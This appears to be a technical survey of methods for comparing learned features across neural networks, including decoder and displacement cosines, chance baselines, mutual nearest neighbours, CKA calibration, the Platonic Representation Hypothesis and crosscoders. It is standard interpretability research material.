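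Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that cosine similarity can miss strong effects between features, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, they deleted individual latents from the output of one layer's feed-forward block and counted a strong effect whenever a latent after that layer changed its activity by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of the 38,125 strong effects they found, the affected latent had a cosine below 0.7 both with the deleted latent and with the earlier latent that was active alongside it. High cosines were still informative, since the deletion had a strong effect 70% of the time when the deleted and affected latents had a cosine of at least 0.7. In a partial test on Gemma-3-4B, a 0.7 cut-off would miss a smaller share of strong effects, 54%.

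The other two cosines compare activations. Write $a_x$ for A's activation on input $x$ after mapping, and $b_x$ for B's. The position cosine and the displacement cosine are

$$\cos(a_x,\; b_x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(a_x - a_y,\; b_x - b_y).$$

A displacement is the vector from one input to another. Suppose that, after mapping, A has "cat" at (10, 1) and "dog" at (10, −1), and B has the two positions swapped. The position cosine is 0.98 for both words. But the displacement from "cat" to "dog" points in opposite directions in the two models, so the displacement cosine is −1.

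### What unrelated vectors score

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Pythia-70m, which has a width of 512, the standard deviation is 0.044.

Comparisons of dictionaries seldom use random pairs, though. They look for each latent's best match, and the best of $N$ random candidates scores roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}.$$

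For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the formula gives 0.18, slightly more than the true average of about 0.16 for random vectors. A mean best-match cosine of 0.2 between two such dictionaries is therefore almost no evidence that the models share features. A random pair in 512 dimensions would reach a cosine of 0.7 less than once in $10^{70}$ tries, so scores that high must have some common cause, though it may be something other than both models learning the same feature.

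These baselines assume that the vectors can point in any direction. Activations often vary mainly along a few directions, and decoder vectors may concentrate there too. If all 4,096 vectors lay within the same 50 of the 512 dimensions, the best match between unrelated dictionaries would score about 0.48. It's safer to compute a baseline with the same procedure as the comparison. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares its matched decoder cosine with the score of two random dictionaries of the same size, which accounts for the matching but not for the concentration. Shuffling the pairs of real latents, or running untrained copies of the models, accounts for more.

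### What pushes the figure up

A mean vector that both models share can produce a high position cosine by itself. Let each activation be the shared mean $m$ plus a deviation of typical length $s$, and suppose the two models' deviations are unrelated. The position cosine is then about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+s^2}.$$

If two models' features share a mean three times as long as the typical deviation from it, their position cosine is 0.9 even when the deviations, which distinguish one input from another, are unrelated. Centring the features removes this effect, and displacement cosines avoid it because the mean cancels when one input's features are subtracted from another's. Conversely, if the two models' means point in different directions, the position cosine is low even when the deviations are identical.

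Picking the best match also raises the figure because every latent gets a partner, whether or not the other dictionary contains a counterpart, and a larger dictionary offers more chances of a high similarity by luck. Several latents can also share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, but it still picks pairs for their similarity. Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods gave most latents the same score, so picking pairs by similarity probably raises the figure more than sharing partners does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also ignores the cosine's sign, which doubles the number of chances and lets a latent match one that pushes the activation the opposite way.

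The third source of inflation is scoring a map on the inputs used to fit it. For unrelated random activations, a rotation fitted on $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions gives those inputs a mean cosine of about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 500 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.19. With as many inputs as dimensions, it is about 0.75, which most readers would take for strong agreement. On new inputs, the mean cosine falls to zero. Fitting the rotation to matched pairs of decoder vectors and then reporting the cosine of those pairs causes the same problem.

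### A decoder match that should not exist

McCann's study of nine Pythia-70m copies shows that a high decoder cosine can be hard to interpret. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy and matched the latents across all 36 pairs of copies without rotating them first. The mean best-match cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.5, but only 62% did at the last layer. These results would usually be taken to mean that the nine copies had learned almost the same features.

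Yet one copy's SAE could not rebuild another copy's activations until McCann rotated them. Without rotation, average explained variance fell as low as −2.11 in one layer. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance, so always guessing the mean scores zero, and a score of −2.11 means the squared error is about three times that of guessing the mean.

The rotations looked entirely random. For any rotation,

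$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and a random rotation has a trace close to zero. Its distance from the identity should therefore be about $\sqrt{2\cdot 512}=32$, and McCann measured 31.99 on average. The angles by which the rotations turn the space also fitted a random draw.

This makes the decoder match hard to explain. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is $\mathrm{tr}(R)/d$, which was 0.0006 for these rotations. So if two copies have the same feature, its decoder vectors in the two should be nearly at right angles. Best matches between unrotated dictionaries of 4,096 latents should score about 0.16, not 0.92.

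McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated axes. This is hard to accept because an SAE encodes and reconstructs activations in the same space. If a model's activations rotate, the directions needed to reconstruct them rotate too.

A shared starting point would explain the match better. An SAE's decoder vectors start as random directions. If two SAEs start from the same directions and training barely moves them, their decoders will match regardless of what the models have learned. Suppose training turns each vector until its cosine with its starting direction is $c$, and the two SAEs' vectors turn in unrelated directions. The cosine between the two trained vectors is then about $c^2$. A cosine of 0.92 requires $c=0.96$, a turn of only about 16 degrees.

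Such small turns are plausible. In one training run in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), explained variance levelled off early, while the decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions. McCann's Pythia SAEs were also trained on only about 65,000 tokens (256 sequences of 256 tokens), compared with the 8 billion Paulo and Belrose used. Shared starting points also occur in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains another group's success in matching those SAEs across layers.

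But McCann does not say whether the Pythia SAEs shared a starting point, either in the paper or in a blog post about it, *Features of SAEs are universal*, so it is unclear whether a shared start explains the 0.92. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds could test this, as could applying the fitted rotation to one decoder before matching. After rotation, the match should be high if the SAEs found the same features, but should fall to about the chance level if the 0.92 comes from a shared start.

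The good reconstruction after rotation doesn't depend on the answer, but it is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In a smaller experiment with a two-layer model that checks brackets, McCann gave an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94 to 98% of the noise's variance, compared with 98 to 99% for rotated activations from another copy of the model. A good score may therefore show little more than that the rotation matched the overall shape of the two sets of activations.

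Explained variance can also hide errors in the content of interest. The standard GPT-2 SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of what the paper calls content variance. The two figures differ because a few extreme activations dominate the total variance.

The firing correlations described earlier are a stricter test because they measure whether the same latent is active on the same tokens. They averaged at most 0.08 in any layer before rotation and at least 0.25 after it. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15 and 51%. The rotation recovers some information about individual features, though most latents stay below 0.5 in nearly every layer.

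McCann also compared an early and a late checkpoint from a single training run. At layer 3, the late checkpoint's dictionary had an explained variance of −0.86 on the early checkpoint's activations, which a rotation raised to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which implies an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated copy. An auditor who compares two stages of the same model may therefore need a map as well. McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the most doubtful part of the work, because it covers only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

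### Missing matches within a single model

A low cosine is also hard to interpret, because it can occur without any difference between models. Paulo and Belrose found features without a match even when they compared SAEs trained on the same model.

Researchers at EleutherAI paired the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. They chose this cut-off because, according to their earlier blog post, it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two pairings disagree. In Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, 42% of features passed, compared with 30% for the larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. The blog post gives 53% for the same Pythia layer and dictionary size, so even the overlap within one model is a rough number.

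Adding seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more latents active at once. It also depended on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of latents shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and SAEs that penalise activity instead of keeping the $k$ largest latents.

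Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description was 86.5% accurate at picking out the texts that activated the latent. Its cosine similarity with its paired latent in the other SAE was 0.10. If the SAEs had been trained on different companies' models, a researcher could easily have reported that only one of the models had a legal-citation feature.

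A small example shows how this can happen without any difference in content. Let one SAE divide a three-dimensional region into latents along the three axes, and let another use

$$\tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1).$$

Each set consists of orthogonal unit vectors that span the whole region. But the highest cosine between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so the two dictionaries share no latents at a cut-off of 0.7. This would explain why the unstable latents in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, covered much the same region in every run.

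Before calling a feature exclusive to one model, researchers should train at least two SAEs on each model and measure how much the features of SAEs trained on the same model overlap. If that overlap is 42%, a 40% overlap between models is no evidence that the models differ. A feature that appears in every SAE trained on one model and in none trained on the other is a much better candidate for a real difference.

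### Matching features by when they fire

Researchers can also pair features by their activity and compare the decoder vectors only afterwards. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of models with the same tokeniser on the same text and paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then tested whether the paired latents' decoder vectors are arranged similarly in the two models. This comparison needs no rotation, and the models can have different widths.

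One of the paper's measures, SVCCA, drops low-variance directions and then applies canonical correlation analysis. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their partners in the other model. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

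Both results are far above chance, but they differ in strength because canonical correlation ignores any stretching of the space, while RSA depends on distances. The paired features seem to have similar arrangements up to a linear map but much less similar distances, so their geometry could still differ considerably.

The scores also describe only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs without a shared keyword among their top tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10 to 30% of the pairs remained. For two versions of Llama 3, only 7% remained, with an SVCCA score of 0.3. The random baseline shuffles the partners among the retained features. This shows that the pairing matters, but not how much the two dictionaries share. The filtering would remove a feature that only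 one model has.

The paper also compares groups of related features. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. For 228 features about time, the scores were 0.59 and 0.05. The smaller group has a higher chance level because a linear map can fit a few points more easily than many, so raw scores aren't comparable between groups of different sizes. In two Gemma models, 21 country features scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, but the difference was not statistically significant.

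### Positions and displacements in 44 models

Shang and colleagues compared the position and displacement cosines directly. They aligned 25 vision models and 19 language models in pairs, using the held-out procedure described earlier. They compared both single inputs and concepts such as "dog", representing each concept by the average over its members.

| Average cosine | Inputs, position | Inputs, displacement | Concepts, position | Concepts, displacement |
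|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The step from "cat" to "dog" has nearly the same direction in two language models, but the positions of the two concepts agree much less. Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs but not the inputs' locations.

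Much of that contrast may come from a single constant vector per model. The researchers fit the rotation to centred activations but then add each model's mean back. The means cancel in displacements and stay in positions. Suppose the centred activations of the two models have a typical cosine of $\rho$ and a typical length of $s$, and the two means are unrelated and both of length $m$. The displacement cosine is then about $\rho$, and the position cosine about

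$$\rho\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+m^2}.$$

A mean only about a quarter longer than the typical deviation is enough to lower the cosine from 0.91 to 0.36. Without the means, the two cosines would be roughly equal. It is therefore better to describe the models as agreeing on the arrangement of concepts and differing by a constant offset.

A control measure in the same study supports this reading. The cosine

$$\cos(a_x-b_x,\; a_y-b_y)$$

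tests whether the gap between the two models is the same for two different inputs. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 in all conditions, including for untrained networks, so a high value needs no learning at all. The rough model above predicts 0.94 for concepts in language models, which is inside that range, but 0.79 for single inputs, which is below it. The offset is probably not the whole story. The displacement cosine, by contrast, was close to zero for untrained networks. Its high values in trained models therefore reflect something the models learned.

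Part of the rise from 0.73 for inputs to 0.91 for concepts is likely due to averaging, which removes the peculiarities of single examples. The 0.91 is therefore a good summary of how two models arrange broad concepts, but not of how they treat a particular sentence. A high score also doesn't imply similar abilities, since Llama3-8B and the much smaller Bloomz-560M had a displacement cosine of 0.61 on single inputs.

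The choice between the two cosines matters most when one model is a modified version of the other. Shang and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for ten more epochs on image classification and compared it with the original after each epoch. The position cosine changed by less than 0.05, but the displacement cosine in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72. An auditor who looked only at positions would have concluded that the extra training changed almost nothing.

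The opposite happened when a vision model was trained to copy only the similarities between inputs in a teacher model. Its displacement cosine with the teacher rose from 0.48 to 0.74, while its position cosine stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Training it to copy the teacher's activations themselves raised both cosines.

### Shared and private components

An average over all directions can hide a few on which the models disagree completely. Shang and colleagues therefore sort the directions of the common space by agreement. They rotate $M$ models into that space, which gives whitened tables $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ for the same $n$ inputs, and calculate the covariances $C_{ab} = Z_a^\top Z_b/(n-1)$ between models $a$ and $b$. The average over all ordered pairs of models is

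$$S = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} C_{ab}.$$

For a unit direction $v$, the number $v^\top S v$ is the average covariance between two models' activations along $v$. Because the tables are whitened, this is also the average correlation. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions of strongest agreement. The top $r$ eigenvectors span the shared component, and the bottom $r$ span the private component.

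With equal numbers of dimensions, the shared component had the higher displacement cosine, as expected from how the method selects it. More informatively, linear classifiers also recognised ImageNet's object categories better from the shared component, and did poorly with a small private one. The two components had little linear dependence on each other, which whitening largely guarantees, but considerably more nonlinear dependence, so the information in the private component is not separate from that in the shared one.

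Shang and colleagues interpret the private component as carrying model-specific capabilities. Their evidence comes from ShadowCLIP, which leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a small trained module that receives features from DINO, a vision model that captures finer visual detail. On MMVP, a test of such detail, the score rose from 19.3% to 26.0% for the smaller version and from 20.0% to 29.6% for the larger. ImageNet accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

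This shows that DINO's features contain something useful that CLIP lacked. It doesn't show that the useful part is in the private component, because the module receives DINO's whole representation. ShadowCLIP also trains a second module on the text side, with a language model as its teacher. Without that module, the MMVP scores fell to 19.3% and 20.0%, the same as CLIP's, so DINO's features produced no gain on this test without changes to the text side. A direct test would feed the shared and private parts of DINO's representation to the module separately and compare the gains.

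The private component is still a sensible place to start looking for differences, but not everything in it may be a capability. It consists of the directions with the lowest average agreement across all the models, so it can include features that two models share and the others lack, noise, and content that all the models have but that a rotation cannot line up.

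## Whether rising similarity scores show that models converge

Private components would matter less if they shrank as models improved. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar trend, in which networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and capable networks recover the reality behind both. If the hypothesis holds, strong models have few genuine differences for alignment to erase.

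Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complex ones.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised case, where networks learn which observations tend to occur together and every image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event in the world. The dot product of a network's activations for two observations then equals, up to a constant, the log of how much more often those observations occur together than by chance. Those frequencies are the same for images and sentences, so after centring, the activations of an image network and a sentence network can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Huh and colleagues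 acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover real captions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. According to *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), another published proof has a different weakness, because its idealised setting allows two equally optimal networks to have orthogonal activations.

The main evidence for convergence comes from experiments by Huh and colleagues. Among 78 vision models, they found that those that solved more benchmark tasks resembled each other more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, and the better language models were more similar to the vision models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap reflected noise or real differences between the models.

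### Mutual nearest neighbours and centered kernel alignment

That score is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. For $n$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues used $k=10$, so a score of 0.16 means the two models share on average 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01. The overlap doesn't depend on the choice of axes, the distances to the neighbours or their order within the ten. It also doesn't depend on how the other 1,013 inputs are arranged, as long as they stay outside the ten.

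Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. Let $K_A = X_AX_A^\top$ be the table of dot products between model A's centred activations, and $K_B$ the same for B. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle_F}{\|K_A\|_F\,\|K_B\|_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities. Rotations and changes of overall scale leave it the same, while stretching one direction changes it. The directions with the most variance contribute most, so a weak feature has little influence.

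Removing a feature from one model can leave both scores almost unchanged. In the earlier example of topic and tone, suppose tone is 0.9 times as strong as topic in model A and 0.2 times as strong in model B. In both models, each input's nearest neighbour is the input with the same topic, so mKNN with $k=1$ is a perfect 1. CKA is 0.80. If we delete tone from B, mKNN stays at 1 and CKA falls only to 0.78.

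Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models that handle the same type of data. They preferred mKNN because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but their evidence therefore concerns a much weaker kind of agreement than their proof does.

### Finding the chance level by shuffling

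Larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, one of which is width. For independent random activations with $d$ dimensions of equal variance, CKA on $n$ inputs averages about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when $d=n$. In the comparison of vision and language models, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8.

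The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score will be higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data. They shuffle the rows of one model's table, which pairs each picture with a random caption. The shuffle keeps each model's own geometry and destroys only the correspondence between the models. They repeat this a few hundred times and set a threshold $c$ at the 95th percentile of the scores. The calibrated score is

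$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the maximum again, so the threshold also accounts for picking the highest score.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models using 204 pairs and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

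| Correlation with capability | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, the rise in global similarity largely disappeared, including for the Procrustes distance, the error left after the best rotation. Calibration hardly affects mKNN because its chance level is about 0.01 at any width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Even the distances between near neighbours did not converge, since a version of CKA restricted to nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration.

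### When calibration removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum similarity score over layers can remove a real trend. The threshold follows the highest chance level of CKA, which occurs in layers whose activations spread over many dimensions. These may not be the layers where the two models agree most.

Suppose the best layer pair scores 0.50 for a small model and 0.60 for a large one, and that pair's chance level is 0.10 in both cases. If another layer pair of the large model has a chance level of 0.40, the threshold for the large model rises to about 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.44 for the small model to 0.33 for the large one, even though the raw score rose. With a threshold of 0.10 for both models, the calibrated score would have risen from 0.44 to 0.56.

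Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They calculated the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision models. This correlation is 1 if the score always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

| Model family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
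| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The raw score grew faster than the threshold only in Pythia, which was also the only family where the trend persisted. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their explanation may be incomplete, though. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted it wouldn't. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish any trend.

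The neighbour trend is also less secure than it looks. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before comparing models. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it.

Global similarity between language models can be high even after a correction for chance. For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They compared these directions across model families with debiased CKA, which averages zero for unrelated models. The score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. Much of this similarity was already present in the models' output vectors for the words, which scored 0.64 by themselves. The similarity grew with model size up to about one billion parameters and then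 levelled off, so it is better evidence that language models are alike than that they are still converging.

### Larger test sets and looser pairings

In a collection of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can agree on a neighbour only because the collection holds nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model may match a photo of a car to photos of cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption to captions about the same model of car, whatever the pose.

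For one vision model and one language model, the mKNN score with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 on 1,024 inputs to 0.008 on 15 million. The score stayed stable when $k$ was always 1% of the inputs. On a million inputs, scores no longer rose with language-model capability at $k=10$, but they still did when $k$ was 1% of the inputs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

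Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed $k$ is a stricter test on a larger collection, so part of the fall comes from the change of scale. But their measurements also show a real difference between modalities. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly changed. Vision and language models therefore differ in their close neighbours much more than copies trained from different seeds do, at least when seed variation is measured in that language model.

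Koepke and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each image has one caption. The overlap fell when they added up to eleven captions per image or twelve images per caption. They attribute the fall to a defect in the score, because adding near-copies on one side changes the neighbour lists even if the models haven't changed.

To judge how much agreement is possible, the researchers compared vision–language pairs with pairs of vision models, using ImageNet images with long generated captions. Vision–language agreement reached 83 to 92% of the level between vision models in CKA, but only 51 to 58% in RSA, which here compares the order of all distances. Captions longer than about 250 words didn't increase agreement further, so missing detail in the captions probably doesn't explain the gap. Within single ImageNet classes, where the distinctions are finest, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the level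 between vision models, which fits poorly with the idea that the models differ mainly in fine detail.

Whether the trend continues in newer language models depends on the captions and on the measure of capability. On reasoning benchmarks, Koepke and colleagues found that a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than a plain average did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend persists when the captions are informative. Across 21 language models, the correlation between mKNN and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 with detailed human-written captions, 0.46 with Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the trend. Scores on mathematics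 problems did not correlate significantly with mKNN.

These results restore the trend only for coarse agreement, because Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Even their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored far below the roughly 0.5 they found for two models of the same modality.

### Shared neighbours at different distances

CKA differs from mKNN both in covering the whole collection and in depending on numerical distances, so contrasting the two measures mixes two questions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions with minimum spanning trees. Each tree connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length. Two models' trees can have the same links even if the lengths differ.

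The overlap between trees rose with model size much as mKNN did, and over 204 pairs the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues take this as evidence that relations between inputs converge across the whole collection and not only in local neighbourhoods. They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its distances in the two models, after normalisation, and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. At $\tau=1$, the neighbour score kept 86% of its value and the tree score 83%. At $\tau=0.1$, they kept 39% and 35%, and at $\tau=0.01$ less than 6%.

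A stricter weight must lower the scores, so the fall alone is weak evidence. The scores kept 83 to 86% of their value at $\tau=1$, which suggests that the distances of shared neighbours typically differ by some 15 to 20%. That may still be a large difference, because distances in high-dimensional spaces often lie within a narrow range. The rise in scores with model size also flattened as the weights became stricter. This is stronger evidence, and it suggests that larger models agree more on which inputs are related than on how closely they are related.

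The claim about the whole collection is weaker. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but this overlap has not been shown to change with model size.

### Signal, bias and noise

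Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why neighbours agree better than distances. They write a model's activation for input $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,(z(x)\odot m(x)) + \eta(x).$$

The list $z(x)$ has a 1 for each attribute that applies to the input and a 0 for each that doesn't. This list is the signal, and it is the same for all models. The strengths $m(x)$ multiply $z(x)$ entry by entry, and the columns of $A$ are the directions of the attributes. The strengths and directions are the bias because they vary with architecture and training. The noise $\eta(x)$ is the error from learning on limited data.

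If the directions are nearly orthogonal and the noise is small, the similarity of two inputs depends mainly on how many attributes they share. Each input will then have mostly the same neighbours across good models, even if different strengths and angles make the distances differ.

Several results support this account. Sparse autoencoder features often agreed more across models than the raw activations did. Subtracting each model's mean consistently raised agreement, which fits the earlier finding that constant offsets lowered the position cosines. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as with sampling error. A low score on a rare subject may therefore mean that one model learned it poorly.

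But the account assumes that every model has the same attributes, each with at least a minimum strength wherever it applies. That assumption rules out the difference in content that an auditor is looking for.

### How a score can rise while a difference remains

The same equation shows what happens if one model lacks an attribute. Suppose every input has 50 attributes of equal strength along orthogonal directions, and two inputs share 40 of them. Their cosine similarity is 40/50, or 0.80. In a model that lacks one of the shared attributes, it is 39/49, or 0.796. Few neighbour lists would change, and a modest improvement in the other attributes could easily raise the overall score despite the missing one.

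Averaging hides rare features even when their effects are large. If a feature matters for only one input in a test of 1,024, replacing all ten of that input's neighbours changes its contribution to mKNN by at most 0.001. The test inputs may also not activate the feature at all. For example, Wikipedia picture captions are a poor test for the Communist Party feature that Anthropic reported in Qwen.

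A similarity score can also stay high after most of a representation's dimensions are removed. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 principal components retained most of the agreement between vision and language models, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. They suggest that the other directions mainly hold noise or information specific to one modality. Those directions may be unnecessary for transferring labels for broad concepts, and a rising score is a good sign for that purpose, but an auditor has to search them for differences between the models.

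mKNN gives a separate overlap value for every input, and these values are more useful than their average for finding a feature that only one model has. One can list the inputs with the lowest values and check whether two seeds of the same model also disagree on them. If the seeds agree on an input but the two models don't, that input is worth examining for such a feature.

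## Training one feature dictionary for several models

A low overlap score can show which inputs two models treat differently, but not which feature is responsible. Researchers can look for that feature by training one dictionary on both models at once and checking which model uses each latent, which avoids having to match two separate dictionaries afterwards. But a shared dictionary can still obscure a real difference between the models or produce a false one, depending on how training encourages the models to share latents.

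### How a crosscoder works

The usual tool is the crosscoder, from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). It takes the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ of two models on the same text and turns them into a single list of latent activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{enc}h_A + W^B_{enc}h_B + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common list:

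$$\hat h_A = W^A_{dec}\,z + b_A, \qquad \hat h_B = W^B_{dec}\,z + b_B$$

So latent $i$ has one activation, $z_i$, but two decoder vectors, $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$. Training minimises

$$\|h_A-\hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B-\hat h_B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\|d^A_i\|+\|d^B_i\|\right).$$

The last term is the L1 penalty. It penalizes each active latent in proportion to what the latent adds to the two models, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

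A crosscoder needs no alignment map. Applying the same rotation to all of model B's activations and to B's encoder and decoder weights would leave $z$ unchanged. The models can also have different widths. Two models share a latent if it helps reconstruct both models' activations on the same inputs, whatever direction it has in each.

But with a common list, a latent is active for both models or for neither, so it can't record that a feature fires on more inputs in model A than in model B. The crosscoder has to express such a difference some other way, for instance with an extra latent.

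To decide whether a latent is shared or exclusive, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^B_i\|-\|d^A_i\|}{\max(\|d^A_i\|,\|d^B_i\|)}\right).$$

This relative norm is 0 if only A uses the latent, 0.5 if the latent's vectors for A and B are equally long, and 1 if only B uses it. They call a latent exclusive to B if its relative norm is at least 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

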